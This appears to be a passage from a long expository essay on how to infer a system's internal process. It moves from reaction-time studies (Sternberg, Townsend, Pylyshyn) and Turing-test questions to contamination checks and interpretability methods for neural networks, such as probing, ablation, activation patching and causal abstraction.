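| Division into sub-capacities | It multiplies by finding partial products and adding them | Evidence that it has each sub-capacity and uses it for this task, from selective effects on behaviour or from inside the system |
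| A specific process | It gets 56 by doubling 28 | Evidence that distinguishes this process from others with the same output, usually including the effects of changing an intermediate state |
| Success in new conditions | It will also multiply twenty-digit numbers correctly | Tests in those conditions and, where tests cannot cover enough cases, evidence that the process will still work there |

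## What behaviour can show about the process

Processes that give the same answers may differ in how long they take, which mistakes they make and which conditions disrupt them. An investigator who cannot look inside a system can use these differences to rule out some of the processes it might be using.

Suppose that each addition in the multiplying devices takes a tenth of a second, and that looking up an entry in the stored table always takes the same time. The repeated-addition device needs 0.7 seconds for 7 × 7 and 0.8 seconds for 7 × 8. The doubling device takes longer on 7 × 7 than on 7 × 8, because it needs four additions for 7 × 7 (two to reach 14 and 28, and two to add up 7, 14 and 28) but only three for 7 × 8. The device with the table is equally fast on both. A user with a good stopwatch could therefore tell the devices apart without opening them, provided nothing else affects the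 times. If the manufacturer had added a variable delay to the table, the user would draw the wrong conclusion from the times.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's performance on a test from its competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. Millière and Buckner describe performance as defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further findings can overturn it. A system can succeed without having the ability or fail despite having it.

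*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of questions that a language model could answer correctly for the wrong reason. One says that Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and asks where he might go. The options include "populated areas", "the desert" and "race track". A model could choose correctly because "people" and "populated areas" are strongly associated, without working out anything about Sammy. Another question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Anyone who has read the definition of "appeal to ignorance" can recall the answer, and someone who has never met the term would struggle to derive it. A correct answer to either question is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

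Failures can also be misleading, because a system may compute the right answer and still fail the test. A calculator with a damaged display may compute every product correctly but show some of them wrongly. A language model may solve a problem but give the answer in a format that the marking program rejects.

A tester can check these explanations by removing the supposed cue or obstacle. If a misleading cue explains a success, the success should disappear without the cue. If an unrelated obstacle explains a failure, performance should improve once the tester removes it, for example by connecting the calculator to a printer. Without such tests, people can explain away any success or failure that doesn't fit their view.

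### Sternberg's memory-scanning experiment

Saul Sternberg's experiment on memorised lists, which Rumana used to discuss explanation, is a well-known attempt to infer a process from response times. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) studied how people check whether a digit is among several they have just memorised. On each trial, his participants, eight in all, saw a series of one to six different digits, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. They pulled one lever if it had been in the series and another if it had not, as fast as they could without making mistakes. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 per cent of trials, so their accuracy gave Sternberg almost no evidence of how they did the task.

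The response times were more informative. They rose by about 38 milliseconds for each additional digit in memory, and a straight line fitted the averages almost perfectly. For a series of *s* digits, the average time in milliseconds was roughly

T(s) = 397 + 38s

or about 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six. Sternberg interpreted the 397 milliseconds as the time for everything that does not depend on the length of the series, such as taking in the test digit and moving the hand. He interpreted the 38 milliseconds as the time for one comparison between the test digit and a digit in memory. On this account the search is serial, which means that each comparison begins only after the previous one has ended.

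Sternberg inferred from the slopes of the response-time lines that the search is exhaustive, meaning that it continues to the end of the series even after a match. If the test digit is absent, participants have to make all *s* comparisons. If it is present and they stop at the match, they make (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average, or three for a series of five. The line for "yes" responses should then be half as steep as the line for "no" responses. But for series of two to six digits, Sternberg found no reliable difference between the two slopes. He suggested that an exhaustive search, despite its extra comparisons, might be faster than pausing after each comparison to check for a match.

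The participants reported silently rehearsing the digits, but they did not report scanning them. The scan ran at 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as people can say digits to themselves, so Sternberg treated rehearsal as a separate process that keeps the digits in memory. In a second experiment, six people used the same set of digits for many trials in a row, and the slope was again about 38 milliseconds per digit. When people instead had to name the item that came after the test item, Sternberg (1967), in *Retrieval of contextual information from memory*, inferred a search that covers only about four items a second and stops at the match. So even if his conclusions are right, people do not search short lists in the same way for every purpose.

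Sternberg also considered a parallel search, in which all the comparisons begin at once. If they always took the same time and finished together, a longer series would not slow the response, so his data ruled this out. A subtler version lets the comparison times vary at random. The response must wait for the slowest comparison, and with more comparisons there is a greater chance that one of them will be slow. For one standard distribution of independent times, the exponential, with an average of *m* per comparison, the average wait is

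m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/s)

The second digit adds m/2 to the wait but the sixth adds only m/6, so the curve should flatten, which Sternberg's curve did not do. He also calculated an upper limit on how fast the wait could grow for any process with independent comparison times, and the observed rise exceeded it.

### Townsend's parallel models

Sternberg's calculation did not cover parallel searches in which each comparison slows down as the number of comparisons grows. James Townsend, a mathematical psychologist, showed that such limited-capacity models can produce the same straight line as a serial search. *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) reviews two decades of work on this problem.

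The simplest case resembles a computer that shares its processing power among several programs. Suppose that one comparison takes 38 milliseconds at full capacity. If *s* comparisons share the capacity equally, each runs at 1/*s* of full speed, and they all finish after 38*s* milliseconds, exactly as the serial model predicts. The slopes for "yes" and "no" responses also match if the system responds only after every comparison has finished.

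Townsend considered models with fixed times unrealistic, but random times can give the same result. In one such model, comparisons run in parallel and finish at random, with a total rate *v* that the system divides equally among those still running. When *k* are running, each finishes at a rate of v/k, so the rate at which some comparison finishes is k × v/k = v. The average wait for the next one is therefore 1/v, however many remain, and a search with *s* comparisons takes s/v on average. A serial search whose comparisons each finish at rate *v* has the same average and spread of total times, so collecting more response times of this kind could never separate the two models.

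Townsend concluded that a rising line is primarily evidence of limited capacity, whether processing is serial, parallel or a mixture. A flat line can be much stronger evidence for parallel processing, since a serial search normally takes longer when there is more to search. He also criticised researchers who acknowledged the problem but still called a process serial because that seemed simpler. Practice makes the line flatter in some tasks, and Townsend found it simpler to suppose that a parallel process had gained capacity than that a serial process had become parallel.

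He recommended experiments that change two parts of a process separately. For example, if operations A and B each take 100 milliseconds, one change to the task might slow only A by 40 milliseconds, and another might slow only B by 40.

| | Neither slowed | Only A slowed | Only B slowed | Both slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 ms | 240 ms | 240 ms | 280 ms |
| Parallel, waiting for both | 100 ms | 140 ms | 140 ms | 140 ms |

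When two changes each slow a different operation, the delays add up if the operations run one after another. If the operations run in parallel, the delays overlap, so making both changes slows the response by less than the sum of the delays from each alone. When the operations' durations vary randomly, the overlap is only partial, but Townsend reported a proof that independent parallel operations still show this pattern if the response has to wait for all of them. The method works only if each change affects just one operation, which the experimenter has to justify on other grounds.

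In *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) write that serial and parallel models are "shockingly hard to tell apart" by experiment. They add that researchers have often confused the serial-parallel question with questions about when a process stops, whether its parts influence one another and how much capacity it has. Sternberg reviewed the evidence in 2016 and still considered a serial, exhaustive search the best explanation, according to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*. Townsend's models do not refute his view, but they show that the straight line and the equal slopes cannot establish it, so the case for it has to rest on other findings.

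### Pylyshyn's strong equivalence

In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn calls a theory weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for the person's input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent if it also specifies the algorithm by which the person produces that behaviour. The three multiplying devices are weakly equivalent to one another, but a theory that the device works by doubling is strongly equivalent to only one of them.

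Pylyshyn (1984) argued in *Constraining Functional Architecture* that behaviour can establish more than weak equivalence, because a psychologist can use different kinds of behaviour in different ways. A theory of arithmetic should produce the answers that people give, and the number of steps in its proposed algorithm should rise and fall with the time people take. The theory should not produce response times as a second kind of answer, since a program could calculate a plausible time and print it next to the result.

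Total time is a poor guide to which algorithm a system runs, because a fast machine and a slow one can run the same algorithm. Pylyshyn instead looked at how the number of steps changes with the input. For example, a computer that can go directly to a named item needs about the same number of steps to look it up however many items it stores, while a machine that emulates this by moving along a tape needs a number that grows with the square of the amount stored. He considered a match in this pattern necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

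The method assumes that more steps take more time, and Pylyshyn acknowledged that this can be false. His own work on mental imagery is an example. In experiments by Stephen Kosslyn, people memorised a map, pictured it, and focused on one place. They took longer to "see" a second place if it was further away. Many researchers concluded that mental images are laid out in something like space. Pylyshyn suspected that people were imitating what happens when someone scans a real map. He and his colleagues asked people to imagine a light going off at one place and coming on at another, and the relation between distance and time disappeared. The original times therefore seem to have reflected how people understood the task rather than a fixed property of how the mind stores images.

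*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* objects more generally that neither timing nor verbal reports can favour one algorithm over another unless each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. If the same step could be a different physical event on each occasion, we would have no reason to expect it always to take the same time. Pylyshyn accepted that such regularity is an empirical matter, but thought psychologists could support it indirectly by checking whether conclusions from timing agree with those from other methods. The objection is a good reason not to rely on timing alone, though agreement between independent methods would be hard to explain if the times were unrelated to the steps.

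Timing is less useful for a language model. A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so the time it takes to produce "56" hardly depends on how it got the answer. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model can take a variable number of steps only by producing intermediate text, which may or may not reveal the process.

Errors can be more informative than correct answers. Pylyshyn describes research on children's subtraction that used detailed rules to explain apparently random mistakes. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 45 to 52 − 17, because 7 − 2 is 5 and 5 − 1 is 4. The same rule predicts 43 for 83 − 46, and a correct answer to 58 − 23. If these predictions hold across many problems, the rule explains the mistakes better than carelessness does. An investigator can look for similar patterns in a model's wrong answers, although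 a different process might produce the same mistakes.

### French's subcognitive questions

French's "subcognitive" questions probe unconscious associations. Before a Turing test, the interrogator asks a sample of people a list of these questions and records their average answers. During the test, she asks the two hidden candidates the same questions and judges the one whose answers are closer to the averages to be the human.

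One question is how plausible "Flugly" would be as the name of a child's teddy bear, and another is how plausible it would be as the surname of a glamorous film star. French expected people to like it for the bear, because it brings to mind "snugly" and "cuddly", and to reject it for the star. Other questions use ordinary words, such as "Rate dry leaves as hiding places". No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but people remember that children hide in piles of them. French argued that nobody could program all these associations in advance, and that a computer could acquire them only by experiencing the world as people do.

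Peter Turney, a computer scientist, replied that a computer could extract them from text. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, used a program that sent queries to AltaVista, a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. For the teddy bear, the program found the pages that contained both "bear" and "teddy", and calculated the proportion in which "bear" appeared near a word beginning with "Flu":

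421 / 508,833 ≈ 0.00083

The corresponding figures were 4 / 21,682 for an accountant in a film and 1 / 12,216 for a glamorous actress. On a scale from 1 to 10, the bear's rating was 10, the accountant's 2 and the actress's 1, the same order as French's. Turney fixed the method in advance and allowed himself one attempt at each question. But he turned the questions into queries himself, and the actress's rating depended on a single page.

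French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried the program on other questions. It rated lawyers about equally low as "slimeballs" and as kangaroos, whereas 26 students put slimeballs near the top. Its ratings of 20 first names for a father and for a mother were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99, and "John" came first in both. The program counted which words appear near each other, and "father" and "mother" often appear in the same passages. French and Labiouse also noticed that the search for "Flu" had left out the "ugly" in "Flugly", so "Fluviana" would have received the same ratings.

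Turney had shown that a few human-like answers can come from a process very unlike a human life. The rejoinder showed that a wider range of questions can expose the difference, especially when the questioner uses knowledge of how the rival process works to choose questions it should get wrong. French and Labiouse went further and let the interrogator discard every question that the program could answer. That is fair if the aim is to detect any difference from people, but it makes the test useless for deciding whether a system is intelligent. French had already made a similar point about the Turing test itself. He imagined islanders who accept that something can fly only if they cannot distinguish it from a seagull on radar, so a helicopter would fail their test.

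Turney's program counted pairs of words, while present language models take account of word order and context, so the program's failures are not evidence about these models. Millière and Buckner report that leading models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. A short conversation is less demanding than the long list of questions French had in mind. But even if a model matched people's ratings on the whole list, it might have learned the associations from what people wrote rather than from experiences like theirs.

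### Altered problems and contamination

A language model's training data may contain the questions later used to test it, or similar ones. Researchers call this contamination, and Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In test-data contamination, the model has seen the test questions or near copies, so it may remember the answers. In task contamination, it has seen other examples of the same type of problem. They compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out how to solve the next one, while the second may complete a familiar pattern.

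Testers can respond by altering the problems. Nwadike and colleagues cite Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), who replaced the fixed questions of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, with many controlled variants. Different alterations test different explanations of success. Suppose the original problem is "A baker fills 7 trays with 8 rolls each. How many rolls are there?"

| Alteration | Example | What continued success counts against |
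|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | A gardener plants 23 rows of 46 bulbs | Remembering the answer to the original problem |
| An irrelevant detail | Five of the rolls are smaller than the others | Using every number in the problem |
| Unfamiliar content | A dax fills 7 wugs with 8 blickets each | Relying on associations with bakers, trays and rolls |
| A new question in similar words | A baker has 7 trays and 8 rolls. How many objects are there? | Multiplying whenever a problem mentions trays and rolls |

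Changing the names and numbers in a problem is a good check for test-data contamination but a weak one for task contamination, because if a model has seen 10,000 similar problems, the variant will also resemble its training data. Changing what the problem requires is a stronger check. So is using a problem whose solution nobody had written down when the model was trained, although the model may still have learned the method from related problems.

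An alteration can also make a problem harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut under test. Multiplying 23 by 46 takes more work than multiplying 7 by 8, and invented words may confuse a reader who could do the arithmetic. A careful tester therefore changes one thing at a time and includes controls, such as the calculation 23 × 46 on its own. Giving people the same variants also helps, since they may make the same mistakes.

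Researchers who train their own models can control what the models are trained on. Millière and Buckner describe an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", to agree with "keys", but a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would give "is" the higher probability. Testers compare the two probabilities. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which the subject stood right next to its verb. Matching the verb to its subject and matching it to the nearest noun give the same result there, so the training text did not favour either rule. The models nevertheless chose the correct verb in new sentences where many words separated it from the subject. The nearest-noun rule cannot explain these successes, and neither can copying from separated examples, because the training text had none. The experiment does not show how the models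 keep track of the subject.

A similar limit applies to the baker's rolls example. A model that passed every test in the table probably wouldn't be recalling an answer or reacting to the word "trays", but it could be multiplying by repeated addition, by doubling or in some other way.

Results of this kind also go out of date, because a newer model may not fail where the tested model did. Anyone who cites an old failure should repeat the test on a current model, using new variants of the questions because the published ones may have been in that model's training data.

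## Testing a proposed process by changing internal states

If researchers can change a system's internal states, they can test a claim about its process by changing one partway through and observing the output. Suppose one device multiplies by repeated doubling and another by repeated addition. An engineer interrupts each device during 7 × 8, when its register holds 28, and replaces that number with 20, which the register would hold at the same stage of 5 × 8. The doubling device then doubles 20 and returns 40. The repeated-addition device still has four 7s to add, so it returns 48. Reading 28 in the register would not have distinguished the devices, because both reach 28 on the way to 56.

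Researchers can run the same kind of test on a neural network, since they can record and set every activation. They write the proposed process as a small causal model and look for activations that might correspond to its variables. They read those activations with a probe, remove them, swap them between inputs, and compare the resulting outputs with the small model's predictions.

### The process as a causal model

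A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Intervening on a variable means ignoring its rule, fixing its value and recomputing everything that depends on it. A causal model of a process specifies what would happen after each such change, which a phrase like "it compares the pairs" leaves vague.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use a task from comparative psychology in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A participant sees two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one pair. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at this task, while pigeons have not, and some researchers doubted that neural networks could learn it in a way that generalises.

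An obvious way to do the task is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results. If x₁ to x₄ stand for the objects and each is 0 or 1, the causal model has three further variables:

- B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂, and 0 otherwise;
- B₂ is 1 if x₃ = x₄, and 0 otherwise;
- C is 1, meaning "yes", if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

A table of all sixteen inputs would give the same answers without anything corresponding to B₁ or B₂.

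Geiger and colleagues also describe a small network with hand-picked weights that does the task. Its first hidden layer, meaning the first layer between input and output, has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The sum d₁ = h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it does not, and d₂ = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The next layer also has four units, with the values max(0, d₁ − d₂), max(0, d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂. The output unit adds the first two of these, subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, and replaces a negative total with 0:

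y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99d₁ − 0.99d₂)

The network's answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is greater than 0.

The preprint prints the last two output weights as +0.99, which must be a slip, because the network then fails whenever both pairs differ.

| First pair | Second pair | Correct answer | y with −0.99 | y with +0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | Yes | 0 (yes) | 0 (yes) |
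| Matches | Differs | No | 0.01 (no) | 1.99 (no) |
| Differs | Matches | No | 0.01 (no) | 1.99 (no) |
| Differs | Differs | Yes | 0 (yes) | 1.98 (no) |

The output formula for a larger version of the network, given in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, confirms that the weights are negative. It subtracts both differences, each multiplied by 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. The weights have to be slightly smaller than 1 in size because with weights of exactly −1, a single mismatch would give 1 − 1 = 0, and the network would wrongly answer "yes".

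### Reading a state with a probe

The causal model narrows the search for candidate states. Any state that corresponds to B₂ must depend on x₃ and x₄ and must come before the output. In this network, h₃ and h₄ are the obvious candidates. In a language model, researchers may have to try many layers and token positions.

Researchers can check a candidate internal state with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the network's activations. They run the network on many inputs, label each set of activations with the property of interest, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. According to Yonatan Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), this can be seen as estimating how much information the activations carry about the property. The test score depends on the probe and examples chosen as well as on the network.

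The information that a state carries about a property is the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the property. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the second pair has a one-half probability of matching, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing h₃ and h₄ removes all of it, but so does knowing x₃ and x₄. A powerful enough probe could therefore "find" the property in the raw input by making the comparison itself.

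Researchers often limit this problem by using linear probes, which can only compare a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. When given x₃ and x₄, a linear probe can correctly classify at most three of the four combinations as matching or not. In the first hidden layer, it can classify all four, because h₃ + h₄ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Its success there is evidence that the network has put the information into a form that later layers could easily use.

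A linear probe's success in reading a property from the hidden units is not evidence that the later layers use that property. A probe can also read h₄ − h₃, which indicates which object in the second pair has the larger value. The later layers depend only on the sum of h₃ and h₄, so this information never affects the answer. A probe would still score 100 per cent on it, just as it would on the property the network does use.

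*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, to illustrate how probes can show that a network carries information about the world, in this case about the board. If a probe can read the position of the pieces from the network's activations, that information is present in them, but testing whether it affects the next move requires changing the activations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares unused information of this kind to what a city map carries about the ink available where it was printed, which nobody uses to navigate.

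### Removing a state

Removing a candidate state tests whether the network needs it. Setting h₃ and h₄ to 0 makes the small network get only eight of the sixteen inputs right, the same as guessing. These units matter for the task, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show what about them matters.

Removing a state requires replacing it with some value, and in this network the choice of value reverses the network's answers. Setting h₃ and h₄ to zero puts them in the state for a matching pair, so the network answers "yes" whenever the first pair matches and "no" whenever it differs. Another common choice is to replace each unit's value with its average, which here is ¼. The sum d₂ is then ½, which no real input produces. If the first pair matches, y = 0.5 − 0.495 = 0.005, so the answer is "no". If the first pair differs, y is negative and the answer is "yes". The two replacements give opposite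 answers on all sixteen inputs, although accuracy falls to 50 per cent with both.

A more selective method removes one kind of information and leaves the rest. In iterative nullspace projection, researchers train a linear probe to read a property, delete the activation direction it uses, and repeat until no linear probe can read that property. In the small network, they would delete the sum of h₃ and h₄ but keep the difference. The state (0, 1) would become (−½, ½), and a probe could still recover which object was larger. The network would then treat every second pair as a match. This is better evidence than zeroing whole units because it links the damage to specific information. But if performance survives, the network may still have used the same information in a form that linear probes cannot read, or from another place.

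### Swapping a state between inputs

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, researchers run the network on a base input, replace the candidate state with the value it takes on a source input, and let the rest of the computation continue. This swap tests whether the state matters, as removing it would, and also whether it matters in the way the causal model specifies.

Suppose the base input is (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second does not, so h₁ to h₄ are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the network's answer is "no". The answer is also "no" for the source input (1, 0, 1, 1), where the second pair matches and the first does not. The source's values for h₃ and h₄ are both 0, so putting them into the base run makes all four units 0. The output becomes 0, and the answer changes to "yes". The causal model predicts this change, because B₁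 from the base and B₂ from the source are equal (both are 1). The swap cannot have worked by carrying over the source's answer, because that answer was "no".

The same two zeros should have the opposite effect when the first pair differs. The network answers "yes" to (1, 0, 0, 1) because both pairs differ. Setting h₃ and h₄ to zero, their state when the second pair matches, gives d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0, so the output rises to 0.01 and the answer becomes "no". This rules out the idea that zeros in h₃ and h₄ always push the network towards "yes".

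A base and a source can be combined in 16 × 16 = 256 ways, and the causal model correctly predicts the result of swapping h₃ and h₄ in all of them. It also predicts that some swaps will have no effect. For example, replacing the state (0, 1) with (1, 0) reverses which object is larger but leaves the pair mismatched, and the answer stays the same. This is direct evidence that the network does not use information about which object is larger. With the misprinted weights, the model's predictions would fail in the 64 cases where the base's first pair and the source's second pair both differ.

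Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps in which the network's output agrees with the causal model's. It equals ordinary accuracy when the base and the source are always the same input. A high score can be misleading if most of the chosen swaps should leave the answer unchanged, since a state with no effect on the output would also pass those tests.

### The matching condition

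Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when interventions on a simple model and on a detailed system have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues state it as an equation:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- L is the low-level system, such as the network, and H is the high-level model, such as the one with B₁, B₂ and C.
- i is an intervention on the low-level system, and L_i is the system after that intervention.
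- Run gives the values that all the variables take once the computation has finished.
- τ (tau) translates the values of the low-level variables into values of the high-level variables.
- ω (omega) translates a low-level intervention into the corresponding high-level one, so H_ω(i) is the simple model after that intervention.

The equation means that changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the change, making it in the simple model and running that model. This must hold for every intervention that ω can translate, not only for ordinary inputs.

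In the worked example, i gives the network the input (1, 1, 0, 1) and sets h₃ and h₄ to 0. Supplying an input counts as an intervention because it fixes x₁ to x₄. Running the network gives h₁ = h₂ = 0 and y = 0. The translation τ ignores the second hidden layer and assigns 1 to B₁ when h₁ = h₂, to B₂ when h₃ = h₄, and to C when y = 0, so B₁ = B₂ = C = 1. On the other route, ω turns the change into "set B₂ to 1", and running the simple model gives the same values.

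The swapped values should be ones that real inputs can produce. If someone set h₃ and h₄ to 5, τ would map their equality to a match, but d₂ would be 10 and the rest of the network would respond as if the pair differed. Interchange interventions avoid this problem for the states they copy, because the values come from actual runs.

For large networks, the equation rarely holds exactly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as approximate causal abstraction, in which the simple model may wrongly predict the effects of some interventions. Researchers then have to decide how many errors to accept and check whether the errors follow a pattern that suggests a different process.

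### States spread over many units

In the hand-built network, each variable has its own units. Trained networks usually spread information over overlapping sets of units, so swapping whole units can change several variables at once. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates this with a network whose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, reach two hidden units through a 20-degree rotation. The first unit holds about 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂, and the second holds about −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. Each unit mixes both inputs, though both can be recovered from the two units together.

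If the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 0), replacing only the first unit gives a state that corresponds to x₁ ≈ −0.20 and x₂ ≈ 0.56, which is no real input. To replace x₁ cleanly, researchers rotate the hidden state back, swap the x₁ coordinate and rotate the result forward again. The general formula is

r_new = (I − QᵀQ)r_base + QᵀQr_source

where r is a list of activations, I leaves a list unchanged, and the rows of Q are the directions that carry the variable. The result keeps the base's values outside those directions and takes the source's values along them.

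Researchers seldom know the directions beforehand. In distributed alignment search, they train Q to make the outputs after swaps agree with the causal model as often as possible. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study used this method on a network that had learned the same-or-different task. The study found no sets of units that matched B₁ and B₂ directly, but it found a match after rotating the activations of a hidden layer. Because the search looks for directions that make the proposed model succeed, its score is meaningful only on swaps not used in training.

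### When a state counts as a representation

People often describe the state that corresponds to B₂ as a representation of whether the second pair matches. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions that Harding set out in 2023 for saying that a state represents a property in a task:

- *Information*: the state carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
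- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible for the state to represent the property wrongly.

A probe can test the information condition, and an interchange intervention can test use. Removing a state gives weaker evidence of use, because the state may matter for reasons unrelated to the information it carries. In Yetman's example, taking away a map that is soaking up spilled milk would affect the kitchen floor, but not because of anything the map shows about the city. If a state is used for its content, changing it should change the behaviour in a way that makes sense given that content. Swapping a matching state into h₃ and h₄ passes this test, because the network then continues as if the second pair matched.

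The misrepresentation condition requires more than correlation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which means that a state can never carry information mistakenly. An experimenter can create a mistake in the small network by giving it two matching pairs and setting h₄ to 1. The network then outputs "no", and the natural explanation is that it represents the second pair as different when it is not.

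Mistakes that arise without interference are harder to interpret. Suppose a trained network fits the simple model except for one mismatched pair, which puts it into its usual state for a match and leads to a wrong answer. The network seems to misrepresent that pair. But a more complicated model, in which the state means "the pair matches or is this particular pair", would fit the network perfectly and leave no mistake to explain. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for preferring the simpler model. It may predict new cases better, or a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. A claim that a state misrepresents something therefore depends partly on having a reason to keep a model that fits imperfectly.

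Yetman leaves out the misrepresentation condition. On his view, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will get lost even though they have a map. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success and failure, because the outcome also depends on the algorithm that uses the state. He and Harding agree that a successful probe is not enough to show that a state represents a feature, so their dispute makes little difference to which experiments a checker should run.

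### The triviality objection

The matching condition allows a choice of translation, and critics have long argued that if this choice is loose enough, almost anything counts as running almost any program. Hilary Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) gave well-known versions of this argument, and Searle remarked that the wall behind him could be running a word processor. Suppose a program goes through states A, B and A, while a rock goes through physical states r₁, r₂ and r₃. If someone labels r₁ and r₃ "A" and r₂ "B", the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order.

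David Chalmers replied that one matching history is not enough to implement a program. A program also specifies what would happen from other states and with other inputs, whereas the labels on the rock cover only what did happen. Chalmers added that to implement a computation whose states have several components, a physical system must have a part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. Applying the matching condition likewise means testing parts separately and considering what would happen if someone changed them.

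Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that this is still too permissive if the translation can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
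- At every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give every variable in the algorithm its own, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

The proof constructs a translation layer by layer. The activations in each layer identify the input, so someone who knew the network completely could use them to work out the value of any variable in any algorithm. The translation relabels the activations so that each variable has its own coordinate, while the spare coordinates preserve everything else. After a swap, it converts the new coordinates into activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The assumption about outputs guarantees that such activations exist. The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs or from earlier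 swaps of this kind, which are the ones researchers normally make.

Geiger and colleagues describe, for example, a circuit in which one part records whether the first pair matches, but no other part uses that record. Another part takes all four inputs and produces the final answer in one step, as a sixteen-entry lookup table could. No part records whether the second pair matches, but an observer can infer it, because the second pair matches exactly when the recorded result equals the final answer. If the circuit's states are relabelled to include this inferred result, the circuit satisfies the matching condition for the model that compares the pairs separately. But to set B₁, the first pair's result, to 1, an experimenter has to fix the idle part at 1 and rewire the other part to check only the second pair, which looks more like installing the proposed process than discovering it.

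Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily they could learn such translations in practice. They trained small networks on the same-or-different task, with lists of four numbers as the objects, until accuracy exceeded 99 per cent. With linear translations, the algorithm that compares both pairs matched the third layer much less well than earlier layers. With flexible non-linear translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. On an untrained network with random weights, their most flexible translation still reached over 80 per cent interchange intervention accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing.

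The researchers also tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights on a task called indirect object identification. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but the researchers could match the algorithm to smaller ones too. They also obtained perfect or nearly perfect matches on randomly initialised models of every size. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Since the untrained models contained no solution to find, the translation must have been mostly responsible for their matches.

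The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it can be learned. Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, and its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every translation they used. They suspected that their non-linear translation was not flexible enough. Even so, a high score cannot show that a network uses a proposed algorithm if an untrained network can get the same score.

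One possible response is to allow only linear translations. In the largest Pythia model, these matched the algorithm well only after training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. Researchers can also run every search on an untrained copy of the network as a control. But allowing only linear translations could miss processes that are there. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small networks trained to repeat a sequence stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a size, a code that linear methods cannot separate. Sutter and colleagues therefore describe a dilemma in which unrestricted translations make matches uninformative, while restricted ones rest on an assumption about how networks store information.

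### Predicting behaviour on untested inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They grant that a network implements an algorithm even when the translation is contrived, because the translation still gives control over the network's output, but they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. Researchers nearly always want to know what a system will do beyond the cases they have examined, and a useful match should help them predict it.

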